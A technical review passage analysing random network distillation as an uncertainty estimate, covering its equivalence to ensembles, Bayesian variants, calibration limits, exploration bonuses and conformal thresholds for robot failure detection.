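The relation also holds before convergence, provided the ensemble trains for the same time at the same learning rate. With a learning rate of 1 and a training time of 0.5, the expected distillation error in the example is 1.62 at the test input and 0.27 at the training input. An ensemble stopped at the same time has variances of 0.81 and 0.14. But if the ensemble trains to convergence and the predictor doesn't, half the distillation error overestimates the ensemble variance, especially on familiar inputs, where that variance is zero.

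### Why the outputs become independent

The calculation so far describes one output, averaged over many random pairs of networks. In practice people train one pair with many outputs, which share every layer except the last. Averaging over outputs can fully replace averaging over pairs only if the outputs are independent.

Before training, the outputs of a network are uncorrelated at any width, because each has its own last-layer weights and these are independent with mean zero. The outputs of a finite network are not independent, however, because they share hidden units. If those units are unusually active at some input, all the outputs tend to be large in magnitude there. As the network gets wider, the average activity of its units converges to a fixed value by the law of large numbers, so this shared randomness disappears and the outputs become independent.

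Training could make them dependent again, since fitting one output changes hidden weights that the others use. How much an error in output $j$ changes output $i$ depends on the inner product of their gradients. In a network with one hidden layer, the hidden weights contribute

$$\frac{x^\top x'}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} v_{ik}\, v_{jk}\; \varphi'(w_k^\top x)\, \varphi'(w_k^\top x'),$$

where $w_k$ holds the weights into hidden unit $k$ and $v_{ik}$ is the weight from that unit to output $i$. For $i = j$ the factor $v_{ik}^2$ is always positive, and the sum gives the hidden layer's share of the tangent kernel. For two different outputs the products $v_{ik} v_{jk}$ have random signs, and their average goes to zero as $n$ grows. The last-layer weights contribute nothing, because each belongs to a single output. Every output therefore trains as if it had the network to itself. Zanger and colleagues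 prove this for deeper networks by working through the layers one at a time.

They call the independence an artefact of the infinite-width limit, in which hidden features don't change. In finite networks, the shared layers still affect the distillation error. For an untrained predictor and target with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units each, the shared units alone give the error a relative standard deviation of about 7%, however many outputs there are.

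### $K$ outputs are worth $K + 1$ networks

At infinite width, then, a pair of networks with $K$ outputs provides $K$ independent signed errors. Each is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $2V$, where $V$ is the variance of an infinite ensemble at that input. Half their mean square follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom:

$$\frac{1}{2K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} e_i(x)^2 \;\sim\; \frac{V}{K}\, \chi^2_K .$$

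By Theorem 3.4, the usual unbiased variance estimate from an ensemble of $K + 1$ networks has exactly this distribution. The ensemble needs one more member because its mean has to be estimated from the same outputs, while the mean of the signed error is known to be zero. The result is stronger than a match in averages because it also determines how unreliable a single run is. A particular run of RND and a particular ensemble will still give different numbers.

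The relative standard deviation of either estimate is $\sqrt{2/K}$, or about 6% with 512 outputs. A relative standard deviation of 10% requires 200 outputs or 201 separately trained networks. An extra output on a layer of 512 units adds only about 500 weights to each of the two networks, whereas an extra ensemble member with two such hidden layers adds more than 260,000.

The argument extends to several inputs at once. Half the average product of the signed errors at two inputs has the same distribution as the ensemble's sample covariance between them.

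### A target that turns the error into a posterior sample

The variance of an ensemble of wide networks is generally not a posterior variance, because the networks' initial functions have one kernel and training corrects them with another. RND has the same mismatch, but its user can fix it by choosing a suitable target.

The variance formula for $e_\infty$ reduces to a posterior variance if the starting covariance $\kappa_e$ equals the tangent kernel $\Theta$. The predictor's random start already supplies $\kappa$, so the target has to supply the remainder, $\Theta - \kappa$. Zanger and colleagues get it from the frozen function that He and colleagues had added to their ensemble members in 2020. The procedure has three steps:

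1. Draw the predictor's starting weights $\vartheta_0$ and keep a copy.
2. Draw a second, independent set of weights, set its last layer to zero, and call the result $\psi^*$.
3. Train the predictor from $\vartheta_0$ to copy, on the training inputs, the target
$$\tilde g(x) = \nabla_\vartheta u(x; \vartheta_0)^\top \psi^* .$$

They call the method Bayesian RND. In the infinite-width limit its signed error is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

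$$\Theta(x, x') - \Theta(x, X)\, \Theta(X, X)^{-1}\, \Theta(X, x'),$$

which is the posterior covariance under the tangent kernel for noise-free labels. Training $u$ to copy $\tilde g$ amounts to training $u - \tilde g$ to output zero, so the signed error is one of He and colleagues' repaired ensemble members with every label set to zero.

In the two-point example, the target contributes 0.92 to the expected squared error at the test input, and the predictor's initialisation contributes 0.76. Their sum, 1.68, is the posterior variance under the tangent kernel. In standard RND the predictor's initialisation only doubles the error, but here it supplies part of the prior. Halving the error would therefore underestimate the variance, as would subtracting the predictor's initial output, which would leave only 0.92.

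The engineered target is a linear function of $\psi^*$ whose features are the gradients of a particular untrained predictor, so each new predictor needs its own target. In a finite network, the target and predictor are dependent because both are built from $\vartheta_0$, and this dependence vanishes only in the infinite-width limit. The 2020 bound requires that the predictor learn about its target only from the training data, so it does not strictly cover Bayesian RND at finite width.

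Standard automatic differentiation tools can compute $\tilde g$ for all outputs at once without storing the gradients. One draw of $\psi^*$ is enough for all outputs, since the gradients of different outputs are orthogonal in the limit. But the program must compute the target at every test input as well as every training input, and store three sets of weights.

### Conservative against one posterior but not the other

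The example now has four reference values for noise-free labels.

| Quantity at the test input | Value |
|---|---|
| Posterior variance under the initialisation kernel | 0.75 |
| Ensemble variance, and half the standard distillation error | 0.76 |
| Standard distillation error | 1.52 |
| Bayesian RND error, and posterior variance under the tangent kernel | 1.68 |

The standard distillation error is conservative relative to the posterior under the initialisation kernel, as the 2020 bound requires. At infinite width, half of that error equals the ensemble variance, which He and colleagues proved is never below that posterior variance. Half the error is therefore also conservative, which the 2020 bound could not guarantee.

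Compared with the posterior under the tangent kernel, the standard distillation error is about 10% too small here, and halving it makes it 55% too small. The shortfall tends to grow with depth. In a ReLU network without biases, with weights scaled so that signals keep their size from layer to layer, every layer of weights contributes equally to the tangent kernel's prior variance. The initialisation kernel contains only the last layer's share. Before training, the expected distillation error therefore equals the tangent kernel's prior variance with two layers of weights, half of it with four, and a fifth with ten.

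Whether RND gives a safe upper estimate therefore depends on which prior one assumes. In deep networks, the error of ordinary RND can be too small by a large factor compared with the tangent-kernel posterior, which Zanger and colleagues treat as the exact one.

### Drawing samples from one distillation model

Each output of a Bayesian RND model gives a posterior sample with the mean missing. To get complete samples, a user trains a separate model to estimate the posterior mean $\mu(x) = \Theta(x, X)\, \Theta(X, X)^{-1} y$. They then pick one of the $K$ outputs at random and add its signed error to that estimate:

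$$\mu(x) + e_i(x).$$

Using the same output $i$ at every input gives one consistent function, which Thompson sampling needs. A model with $K$ outputs provides at most $K$ independent functions, and getting more requires training another model. This still takes far less computation than training a repaired ensemble, which needs a separate network for each sample.

If an ordinary trained network is used to estimate the posterior mean, its random initialisation moves its prediction away from that mean, by an amount with variance 0.76 in the two-point example. All the samples would then share the same offset, so their spread would be right but they would be centred on the wrong function. The shifted labels and predictions of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues avoid this.

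Noisy labels require further changes. Zanger and colleagues derive their results without noise and regard the extension as straightforward, because the posterior formula only needs $\sigma^2$ added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. In training, this corresponds to a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values, but the penalty alone isn't enough. In the two-point example with noise variance 1, using only the penalty gives Bayesian RND an expected squared error of 1.72 at the test input, close to the correct 1.79, but 0.22 at the training input, a third of the correct 0.67. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to the target's outputs at the training inputs makes both values exact. As in the linear model, leaving out this noise distorts the error most where there are data.

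### The numerical check

Zanger and colleagues tested the equivalence on a small synthetic problem. They drew 10 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs from a three-dimensional standard Gaussian. The label was the sum of the three coordinates minus twice their product. They trained an ensemble of 512 two-layer networks with a smooth activation function and compared its variance at the test points with the error of one RND model with 512 outputs. They did the same for the Bayesian versions of both methods.

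The average squared discrepancy between ensemble variance and distillation error fell sharply as the layers got wider, for both the standard and the Bayesian methods. At individual test points, the two estimates became more strongly correlated and closer in scale. The agreement in scale is more informative, since most earlier tests of RND covered only rankings. Some discrepancy would remain even at infinite width, because two independent estimates with a sampling error of 6% each typically differ by about 9%.

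The experiment confirms the algebra and shows that the limit is relevant to networks people can train. It doesn't test calibration, because it compares the distillation error with another uncertainty estimate, not with a model's mistakes. It also uses only ten training points, which is an easy case for the theory because its linear approximation is best on small datasets.

### What the proofs assume

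The most important assumption is that hidden features don't change during training, which holds only in the infinite-width limit and with a suitable scaling of the weights. Zanger and colleagues cite studies in which the same theory predicted the behaviour of wide modern networks well, but they leave open how far the equivalence holds for networks that learn features. In such networks, the ensemble would learn features from the task's labels while the predictor would learn them from a random function, so they would no longer share a kernel.

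The proofs also assume gradient flow on the full dataset, whereas people train in small batches with finite steps. They assume a fixed dataset too, but an exploring agent keeps collecting new data, and its bonus influences what it collects.

Zanger and colleagues conclude that any practical differences between RND, ensembles and Bayesian posteriors must come from departures from these conditions. This follows from their theorem for RND and ensembles of the same design, but it is too strong for posteriors. Even in the ideal limit, standard RND gives 1.52 where the tangent-kernel posterior gives 1.68, and standard RND has no label noise.

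Zanger considers the design of targets the most exciting direction for further work. A target could encode known symmetries, features suited to the task or an existing trained model, and the distillation error would then reflect that knowledge with little extra computation. In the variance formula, however, changing the target changes only the starting covariance, and the predictor's tangent kernel still determines the correction. Suppose a user believes that the two inputs in the example have a correlation of 0.9, builds a target with that covariance and removes the predictor's random start. The posterior variance under the user's prior is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, but the expected distillation error is $1 - 2 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.4^2 = 0.44$, a conservative estimate more than twice as large. To get the posterior under a new prior, the user has to redesign the predictor as well.

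### Predicting the variance directly

The same theory led to a method that needs no random target. *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, starts from the posterior variance under the tangent kernel,

$$\Theta(x, x) - \Theta(x, X)\, \Theta(X, X)^{-1}\, \Theta(X, x).$$

The second term has the form of a trained network's mean prediction at $x$, with $\Theta(X, x)$ in place of the labels. So if the test input is known in advance, one network is enough to compute the variance there. The user labels each training input with its similarity to the test input, trains the network on those labels, and subtracts its prediction at the test input from $\Theta(x, x)$. In the two-point example, the label is 0.8, the prediction is $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, and the variance is $2 - 0.32 = 1.68$. The labels aren't random, so the result has no sampling error as long as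 the effect of the network's random initialisation is removed.

Training a new network for every test input would be impractical. The method therefore gives the network a second input $c$, called the context, and trains it on pairs $(x_i, c_j)$ with the label $\Theta(x_i, c_j)$. At test time the new input takes both places. Formally, the network $q$ multiplies a feature vector for the input by one for the context, and the estimate is

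$$\Theta(x, x) - q(x, x), \qquad q(x, c) = \phi(x)^\top \psi(c).$$

This step is an approximation. The result would be exact if training on one context had no effect on the others, but then the network would learn nothing about contexts it had not seen. Zanger describes this as a trade-off between generalising to new contexts and interference during training. The formula also allows a negative variance, since $q(x, x)$ can exceed $\Theta(x, x)$ when the network generalises badly.

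A second approximation changes which variance the method estimates. Zanger uses only last-layer gradients for the labels to save computation, and reports that they are sufficient in practice. But the last-layer part of the tangent kernel is the initialisation kernel, while the network that fits these labels still trains all its layers. If the rest of the theory held, the estimate in the two-point example would be $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, which is close to the ensemble variance of 0.76 and less than half of the 1.68 the derivation starts from.

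*Contextual Similarity Distillation* plots the single model's estimates next to the variance of 100 networks on a toy regression problem with two input dimensions. In the larger tests, Zanger trained classifiers on one of four datasets of small greyscale images (digits, letters, Japanese characters or clothing) and tested whether uncertainty was higher on the other three and on distorted copies of the first. The detection scores are averages over ten runs.

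| Method | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 3 | 92.3 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 94.0 |
| RND | 94.4 |
| Contextual similarity distillation, training images as contexts | 96.6 |
| The same, with altered copies of the training images | 98.2 |
| The same, with unlabelled images from the test datasets | 98.6 |

RND and the ensemble of 15 performed about equally well, as the equivalence implies, although AUROC compares only how they rank the inputs. The last row has an advantage that novelty detectors rarely have, because its contexts came from the datasets it was supposed to find unfamiliar. The new method also beat the kind of ensemble it was designed to imitate. Part of the gain could come from avoiding sampling error, since a variance estimated from 15 members has a relative error of about 38%, while an infinite ensemble would have none. But the approximations might also have changed the estimate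 in a way that happens to suit this task, and the detection scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Zanger also used the estimate as an exploration bonus in a first-person 3D maze. The agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and a small penalty at every other step. The three versions of the task differed in how far from the goal the agent started. Only the agent with the new bonus found the goal in all ten runs of every version, and the agent with RND came closest to matching its results.

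Both methods measure uncertainty about a single input, so an agent still needs a way to account for unfamiliar states later. In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2026) address this by measuring uncertainty about a whole value function with the squared error between a trained network and a frozen random one. They too use the theory of infinitely wide networks to derive the estimator.

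## 2020 to 2026: Tests of the error as calibrated uncertainty

Zanger and colleagues proved their equivalence for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on a fixed set of noise-free data. In practice, people use small networks, stop training before convergence and keep adding data, and their models often can't represent the truth. When an uncertainty estimate fails under these conditions, RND may have approximated the posterior variance poorly, or the posterior variance may itself be the wrong measure of uncertainty, in which case a better approximation would not help.

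### Models too small for the task

A posterior variance measures uncertainty about which weights are right, assuming that some setting is. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They generated 5,000 training examples from the noise-free curve $y = x + \sin 4x + \sin 13x$, with $x$ between −1 and 2, and fitted networks of three sizes. The largest had three hidden layers of 64 units, and the other two each had one hidden layer, with 2,048 and 64 units. They compared four ways of estimating uncertainty about the weights: dropout, an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with randomised prior functions, and an ensemble with both randomised prior functions and bootstrapping. A fifth method trained a network to output a variance $v(x)$ along with its prediction $f(x)$.

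With the largest network, the ensembles fitted the curve and their variance was large only outside the training interval, as it should be. The two smaller networks could not fit the curve everywhere. None of the four weight-uncertainty methods reliably showed where the fit was wrong, but the learned variance did.

Exact Bayesian inference would have the same problem. Take the single-weight model with prior and noise variances of 1, and suppose the true function is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. After 99 labels, the posterior variance is 0.01. The fitted weight is close to 0, so the squared error is close to 1 at every input, and more data will not reduce it. The learned variance avoids this because its loss for each example,

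$$\frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\, v(x)} + \frac{1}{2} \log v(x),$$

is lowest when $v(x)$ equals the squared error. The loss was designed for noisy labels, but it doesn't matter whether the misfit comes from noise or from a model that is too simple.

Abbas and colleagues did not test RND, but RND should miss these errors too. Its predictor learns to copy a random function, and how easy that function is to copy has little to do with whether the task model can fit the task. A predictor that had converged on the 5,000 inputs would have near-zero error over the whole interval.

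Errors of this kind can ruin an agent's plans. In a second experiment, a DQN agent learned a model of Acrobot, a simulated gymnast swinging on a bar. It used the model to simulate several steps ahead and trained its value function on the results. This could speed up learning when the model had 128 or 64 hidden units, but severely harmed it with 16 or 4 units. Abbas and colleagues then weighted each simulation in proportion to $\exp(-\text{variance}/0.1)$, where the variance accumulates over the simulated steps. For example, if simulations of one, two and three steps have accumulated variances of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.45, their weights are 72%, 27% and 1%.

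With the learned variance, even the agent with the 4-unit model learned faster than one without a model, and eventually performed as well. With the variance of an ensemble, the agent did about equally well at first, but its performance consistently collapsed later in training, probably because the ensemble members converged to similar wrong predictions. In another test with 20 networks of 4 units, the ensemble variance became less correlated with the true error during training, while the learned variance became more correlated. A combination of the two did best throughout.

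Adding a learned variance is therefore a good remedy for planning, where the agent must account for model error from any source. The variance would be a bad exploration bonus because it is also high where outcomes are random, which would bring back the noisy TV problem.

### Bonuses that do not follow visit counts

In *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) describe a problem that comes from how the predictor trains, which they call bonus inconsistency. Before training, when every state is equally new, RND already gives some states a much larger bonus than others. After training, the bonus poorly reflects how often the agent has visited each state.

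The paper that proposed distributional RND, a variant of RND, measured both effects on 100 random datasets. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The comparison after training was with $1/\sqrt{n}$, the usual bonus for a state visited $n$ times.

| Divergence of the bonus | RND | Distributional RND |
|---|---|---|
| From a uniform bonus, before training | 0.038 | 0.007 |
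| From $1/\sqrt{n}$, after training | 0.095 | 0.048 |

Neither mismatch by itself contradicts the Bayesian reading. Before training, the expected error is proportional to the prior variance, which can differ between inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, doubling an input's norm quadruples the prior variance. The remaining initial differences in error between inputs are sampling error from using a single target and predictor.

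RND's labels are noiseless, so a predictor trained to convergence would match the target at a state after one visit. After training, $1/\sqrt{n}$ would be a sensible standard if the labels were noisy, but any bonus left at RND's visited states depends on how far training has progressed. If each visit triggers one gradient step that removes 10% of the remaining difference, the bonus after $n$ visits is $0.9^{2n}$ times its initial value. That is 0.81 after one visit and 0.12 after ten, but less than a billionth after a hundred, when $1/\sqrt{n}$ is still 0.1. The agent can then no longer distinguish a state with a hundred visits from one with a thousand.

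Distributional RND makes the labels random. It uses $N$ frozen targets, and at each visit it picks the output of one of them as the label. A converged predictor $f$ then outputs the average of the $n$ labels drawn so far. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the targets' outputs at a state and $B$ the mean of their squares. The average of $n$ labels has mean $\mu$ and variance $(B - \mu^2)/n$, so the ratio

$$\frac{f^2 - \mu^2}{B - \mu^2}$$

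has an expected value of $1/n$. The bonus combines the square root of this ratio with the squared distance between $f$ and $\mu$, which matters more for states with few visits.

The ratio is unreliable for a single output. Suppose two targets output 0 and 2 at some state, so that $\mu = 1$ and $B = 2$. If four visits give the labels 0, 2, 2 and 2, the predictor learns 1.5 and the ratio is 1.25, when it should be 0.25. If they give 0, 0, 0 and 2, the ratio is −0.75 and has no real square root. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* uses $(f - \mu)^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the labels. This statistic has the same expected value, can't be negative, and gives 0.25 in both cases. In a small test with five states, RND's bonuses differed widely after equal numbers of visits, while the new statistic stayed close to $1/n$.

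That method performed best with the mean of the labels set to 1. If the mean is the same for every state, the target is no longer a draw from a prior over functions. A predictor could learn to output 1 everywhere, which would remove the bonus from states the agent has never seen.

Yang and colleagues also prove that, in a linear model, using more targets reduces the difference between two inputs' initial bonuses. The initial bonus is proportional to $1 + 1/N$, which falls from 2 towards 1 as the number of targets $N$ grows. But this factor is the same for every input, so the ratio between two bonuses doesn't change, and the lemma can't explain the more uniform distribution they measured.

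The variants' scores as agents are harder to interpret because papers report different scores for RND itself. With the distributional bonus, an offline agent averaged 86.0 on the 18 locomotion datasets and 76.0 on the six maze tasks, compared with 82.6 and 60.9 with FiLM-based RND. Yang and colleagues took the FiLM-based scores from a different paper than the one that introduced the agent. Nikulin and colleagues, who introduced it, had reported 85.2 and 76.6, so the distributional bonus scored only 0.8 higher than their agent on locomotion and 0.6 lower on the mazes. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* reports 8,239 for its own method, 6,829 for distributional RND and 5,494 for RND, but RND had scored 8,152 in 2018.

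### Data that arrive in sequence

The equivalence also assumes that the predictor trains on the whole dataset at once, whereas an exploring agent trains mainly on its recent experience. Suppose that in the straight-line model the target's intercept and slope each have prior variance 1, the predictor starts at zero, and there is no noise. The predictor first trains to convergence at $x = 1$, which brings the error there to 0. It then trains only at $x = 0$, which changes its intercept but not its slope, so the expected squared error at $x = 1$ rises from 0 to 0.5. The posterior variance is 0 everywhere, because two noise-free points determine a line, and a predictor trained on both points together would have had no error.

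Such forgetting may explain the rising bonus that Mahankali and colleagues saw in their grid world. Forgetting can't lower the expected error below the posterior variance, because the 2020 lower bound holds for any training procedure, but it makes the agent return to places it already knows. Mixing old observations into each training batch would reduce the problem but would require storing them.

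A change in the environment can cause the opposite mistake. If a robot's gripper wears out, its camera images may stay the same while the actions that work change. The RND error stays low because the images are still familiar, and so does a posterior variance that counts all the old data as valid. Some forgetting would be useful here, but it would have to apply to the labels, which RND doesn't use.

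### Novelty that is irrelevant to the task

In 2018, Osband and colleagues objected that bonuses based on visit counts or state density ignore the task. Their example was a linear bandit, in which an action is a vector $x$ and its reward is $x^\top \theta$ plus noise, with $\theta$ unknown.

For example, let $x$ have two coordinates, with prior and noise variances of 1, and suppose the agent has tried the action $(1, 0)$ a hundred times. The three actions below are all at distance 1 from that action, so a density model that depends only on distance gives them equal bonuses. The last column is for RND with a linear target and a linear predictor that starts at zero.

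| Action | Posterior variance of the expected reward | Density bonus | Expected RND error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | equal | 0 |
| $(2, 0)$ | 0.04 | equal | 0 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 1.01 | equal | 1 |

RND gets this case almost right, and falls slightly short because it lacks label noise. The objection therefore doesn't apply to RND when the target has the same features as the reward.

The RND error can misstate the posterior variance when the target uses different features from the reward. If the agent knows that only the first coordinate affects the reward, the posterior variance at $(1, 1)$ is 0.01, but a target that uses both coordinates still gives an error of 1. The agent then wastes time exploring differences that don't affect the reward. A target that lacks a feature of the reward is worse. Suppose the reward also contains an unknown multiple of the product $x_1 x_2$, which the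 linear target lacks, and the agent has tried $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ a hundred times each. The RND error is then 0 everywhere, although the posterior variance at $(1, 1)$ is about 1. The agent therefore has no incentive to try actions with both coordinates nonzero, which are the only ones that would teach it about the product term.

Osband and colleagues' own remedy was to explore according to uncertainty in the value function, whose networks learn features from the task. RND can gain some of this benefit if both its networks receive features from a model already trained on the task. Römer and colleagues take these features from the frozen image encoder of a robot's control policy. They argue that unusual features predict failures better than unusual raw images do, and that using features lets RND train on a small dataset.

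This has a drawback that *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) describes as feature collapse. A classifier may discard any information that doesn't help it separate its training classes, so an unfamiliar image can end up with the same features as a familiar one. A detector that receives only those features can't distinguish the two images, however well its predictor is trained.

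### Uncertainty about later rewards

Even with the right features, the distillation error covers only a single state and omits uncertainty about the rewards that follow it. In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger and colleagues change the predictor's training so that its error includes this uncertainty.

The method again uses a frozen random network $g$ and a trained network $u$. Both take a state $s$, an action $a$ and a code $z$ for the policy the agent will follow. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, with $a'$ as the policy's next action, the method invents a reward

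$$r = g(s, a, z) - \gamma\, g(s', a', z),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which later rewards count for less. With this reward, $g$ is exactly the policy's value function. The network $u$ has to recover it in the way agents ordinarily learn values, by training towards $r + \gamma\, u(s', a', z)$. The uncertainty is the squared difference between $u$ and $g$.

For example, the data for a chain of three states might contain only action $a$, while the policy being evaluated takes action $b$ in the third state. The data don't constrain $u$ for $b$ there, so it keeps its initial error $e = u - g$. The training label for the second state is $g(s_2, a) - \gamma\, g(s_3, b) + \gamma\, u(s_3, b)$, so $u$ learns a value with error $\gamma e$ there. The error in the first state is $\gamma^2 e$. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the squared errors in the second and first states are 49% and 24% of the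 squared error in the third. RND would show no error in the first two states, because the data contain them.

The signed error behaves as if every reward were zero, just as RND's signed error behaves as if every label were zero, so the proof for RND also applies here. In the infinite-width limit, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of value functions, and $M$ outputs are equivalent to $M + 1$ separately trained networks. As before, an ensemble variance is generally not a posterior variance.

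Zanger and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with four coloured doors, where the task is to open the door of a given colour. The recorded data came from an expert with a systematic weakness, such as being unable to open doors on the north wall. At the start of each episode, the agent could reject the tasks it was most uncertain about, and it then attempted one of the rest. The table shows average returns on the smallest and largest grids.

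| Method | Grid size 5 | Grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, rejecting tasks at random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with a prior on the bonus | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 with prior functions | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 35 with prior functions | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Universal value-function uncertainties | 10.54 | 6.72 |

Plain RND did worse than random rejection. Most combinations of grid and task were in the data, so novelty at the first step was a poor predictor of whether the agent would later have to leave the recorded path. The new method used one pair of networks and matched the ensemble of 35. The test depends only on how the uncertainties are ranked, so it does not show that their size is right.

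Another approach estimates uncertainty at each step and adds it up along the agent's path. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) gives an equation of this kind whose solution, under the paper's assumptions, is exactly the posterior variance of the value. Such an equation needs each step's uncertainty in the units of reward, which the raw RND error doesn't have.

### Setting a threshold without units

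An RND error of 3 can't be interpreted on its own, because multiplying the target's outputs by ten can multiply the error by a hundred. Robotics engineers have avoided this problem with conformal prediction, which compares each score with earlier ones. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to set alarm thresholds for several scores, including RND's. Römer and colleagues also use it in their failure detector, FIPER.

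In the simplest version, the engineer records some successful runs that were not used to train the predictor and notes the highest score in each. Suppose there are nine runs, with highest scores of 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 3.5, 3.6 and 4.2, and the aim is to raise a false alarm in at most 10% of successful runs. The threshold is then 4.2. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has a one in ten chance of exceeding 4.2. With a threshold of 3.6, the chance would be two in ten.

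For $n$ runs and a false-alarm rate $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, with $k = (n+1)(1-\delta)$ rounded up. Using $n + 1$ instead of $n$ matters when there are few runs. With ten runs, a new run exceeds the ninth-smallest score 18% of the time, not the 10% that using $n$ would imply. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which applies conformal thresholds to scores other than RND's, omits this correction and accordingly calls its error level approximate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also compares each run's highest score with a single threshold, the 0.9 quantile of the calibration runs.

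The threshold adjusts to any scale of the target but doesn't turn the error into a variance. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so it would hold just as well for a score made of random numbers, which would detect about 10% of failures. Römer and colleagues point out that a guarantee about detecting failures would require examples of failures, which they deliberately don't use.

The 10% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that many individual detectors miss the stated level even when the average meets it. If the threshold is the highest score from nine calibration runs, about 39% of calibration sets produce a detector with a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

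Römer and colleagues trained RND and set the thresholds on the same runs. They acknowledge that their guarantee strictly requires separate data, but report that sharing worked well. The predictor has already fitted those runs, so their scores, and therefore the threshold, tend to be too low. For the two tasks on real robots, they had only ten runs. A new run would score above all ten about one time in eleven, so a threshold taken from them cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%. The reported results are averages over nominal rates from 1% to 10%, including rates below that limit.

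The scores also change during a run, so a constant threshold is insensitive at moments when scores are normally low. A separate 90% threshold for each moment is more sensitive, but a successful run then has many chances to trigger a false alarm. If a run had 20 independent moments, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 88%. Both groups therefore also use a band whose height varies over time, and a successful run should stay inside it from start to finish. Römer and colleagues compared all three methods for their full detector, which also uses the robot's proposed actions.

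| Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs without an alarm | Covered by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 87% | yes |
| Band for the whole run | 72% | 84% | yes |
| Separate for each moment | 91% | 65% | no |

The main results use the separate thresholds, which scored best on a measure that rewards early detection. This version has no guarantee, and it raised a false alarm in about a third of successful runs. The two versions with a guarantee had false-alarm rates of 13% and 16%, which were still above the nominal levels. The test runs included changed objects and starting positions, to which the guarantee doesn't apply.

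Xu and colleagues tested this last limitation. In simulation, thresholds from normal runs still worked after a bump moved the camera by 10 cm. On real robots, they changed the starting conditions by crumpling a towel and placing a blue spatula next to it, or by using a green towel when training had used only white and grey ones. With thresholds from normal runs, most scores then flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures. Alternatively, they propose recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting, but this requires knowing that setting in advance.

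As a score, RND did well but was rarely the best. In simulation, it was among the top three of nine methods in 10 of 16 accuracy comparisons and came first in two. On the real robots, it was in the top three in 8 of 12 and never first. Xu and colleagues' own density model of the observations came first most often. In Römer and colleagues' tests, RND alone gave earlier warnings than every other method except one that could hardly distinguish failures from successes. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the first two percentages in the table) was 67%, compared with 78% for the full detector. The robot can often handle an unfamiliar scene, which RND's score does not take into account.

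### Ensembles and single-pass methods under shift

Comparisons of RND with ensembles, from the CIFAR-10 tests of 2020 to the detection scores of 2026, have measured how well each method ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. A direct test of calibration would instead compare the size of RND's error, and of an ensemble's variance, with the task model's mistakes. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their robot tests because RND had beaten ensembles in earlier work and because they take too much computation.

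Agreement with an ensemble would not show that the RND error is calibrated, because the ensemble may also omit part of the uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses the bootstrap to divide epistemic uncertainty into a part due to randomness in training, such as different starting weights, and a part due to which data were sampled. A deep ensemble captures only the training part. That part was much larger in the paper's experiments, which would explain why ensembles work well. But in the single-weight model with nine noisy labels, 90% of the posterior variance comes from the label noise, and neither a standard ensemble nor standard RND includes that share. The paper's result is therefore reassuring for networks like those it tested, but not for small models with noisy data.

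There is better evidence on other methods that, like RND, need no ensemble. Postels and colleagues tested several that estimate uncertainty in a single pass through the task network, but did not include RND. They measured what they call calibration by sorting predictions from most to least certain and checking how much more accurate the more certain ones were, on a scale where random sorting scores 0 and perfect sorting scores 100. This still tests only the order of the uncertainties, but it compares that order with the model's errors rather than with how unfamiliar the inputs are, which is closer to what a user needs.

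Postels and colleagues found that the best single-pass methods were about as good as dropout and ensembles on small images that were rotated or blurred with noise. On CIFAR-10, for example, one single-pass method scored 64.6, compared with 65.5 for dropout and 60.6 for an ensemble. In a harder test, the network had to label every pixel in street scenes from a driving simulator. They trained it on midday scenes, then lowered the sun until it was below the horizon. Dropout scored 91.2, the two single-pass methods chosen for their good results on small images scored 66.7 and 72.5, and the network's own class probabilities scored 25.9. They did not test ensembles on the street scenes because of the memory required.

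The two single-pass methods had detected unfamiliar images well, but they did not predict the network's mistakes well under a realistic shift. RND could well have the same weakness. At dusk every street scene is unfamiliar, but the network still labels some of them correctly. RND's error is computed without the task's labels, so it contains little information about which scenes those are.
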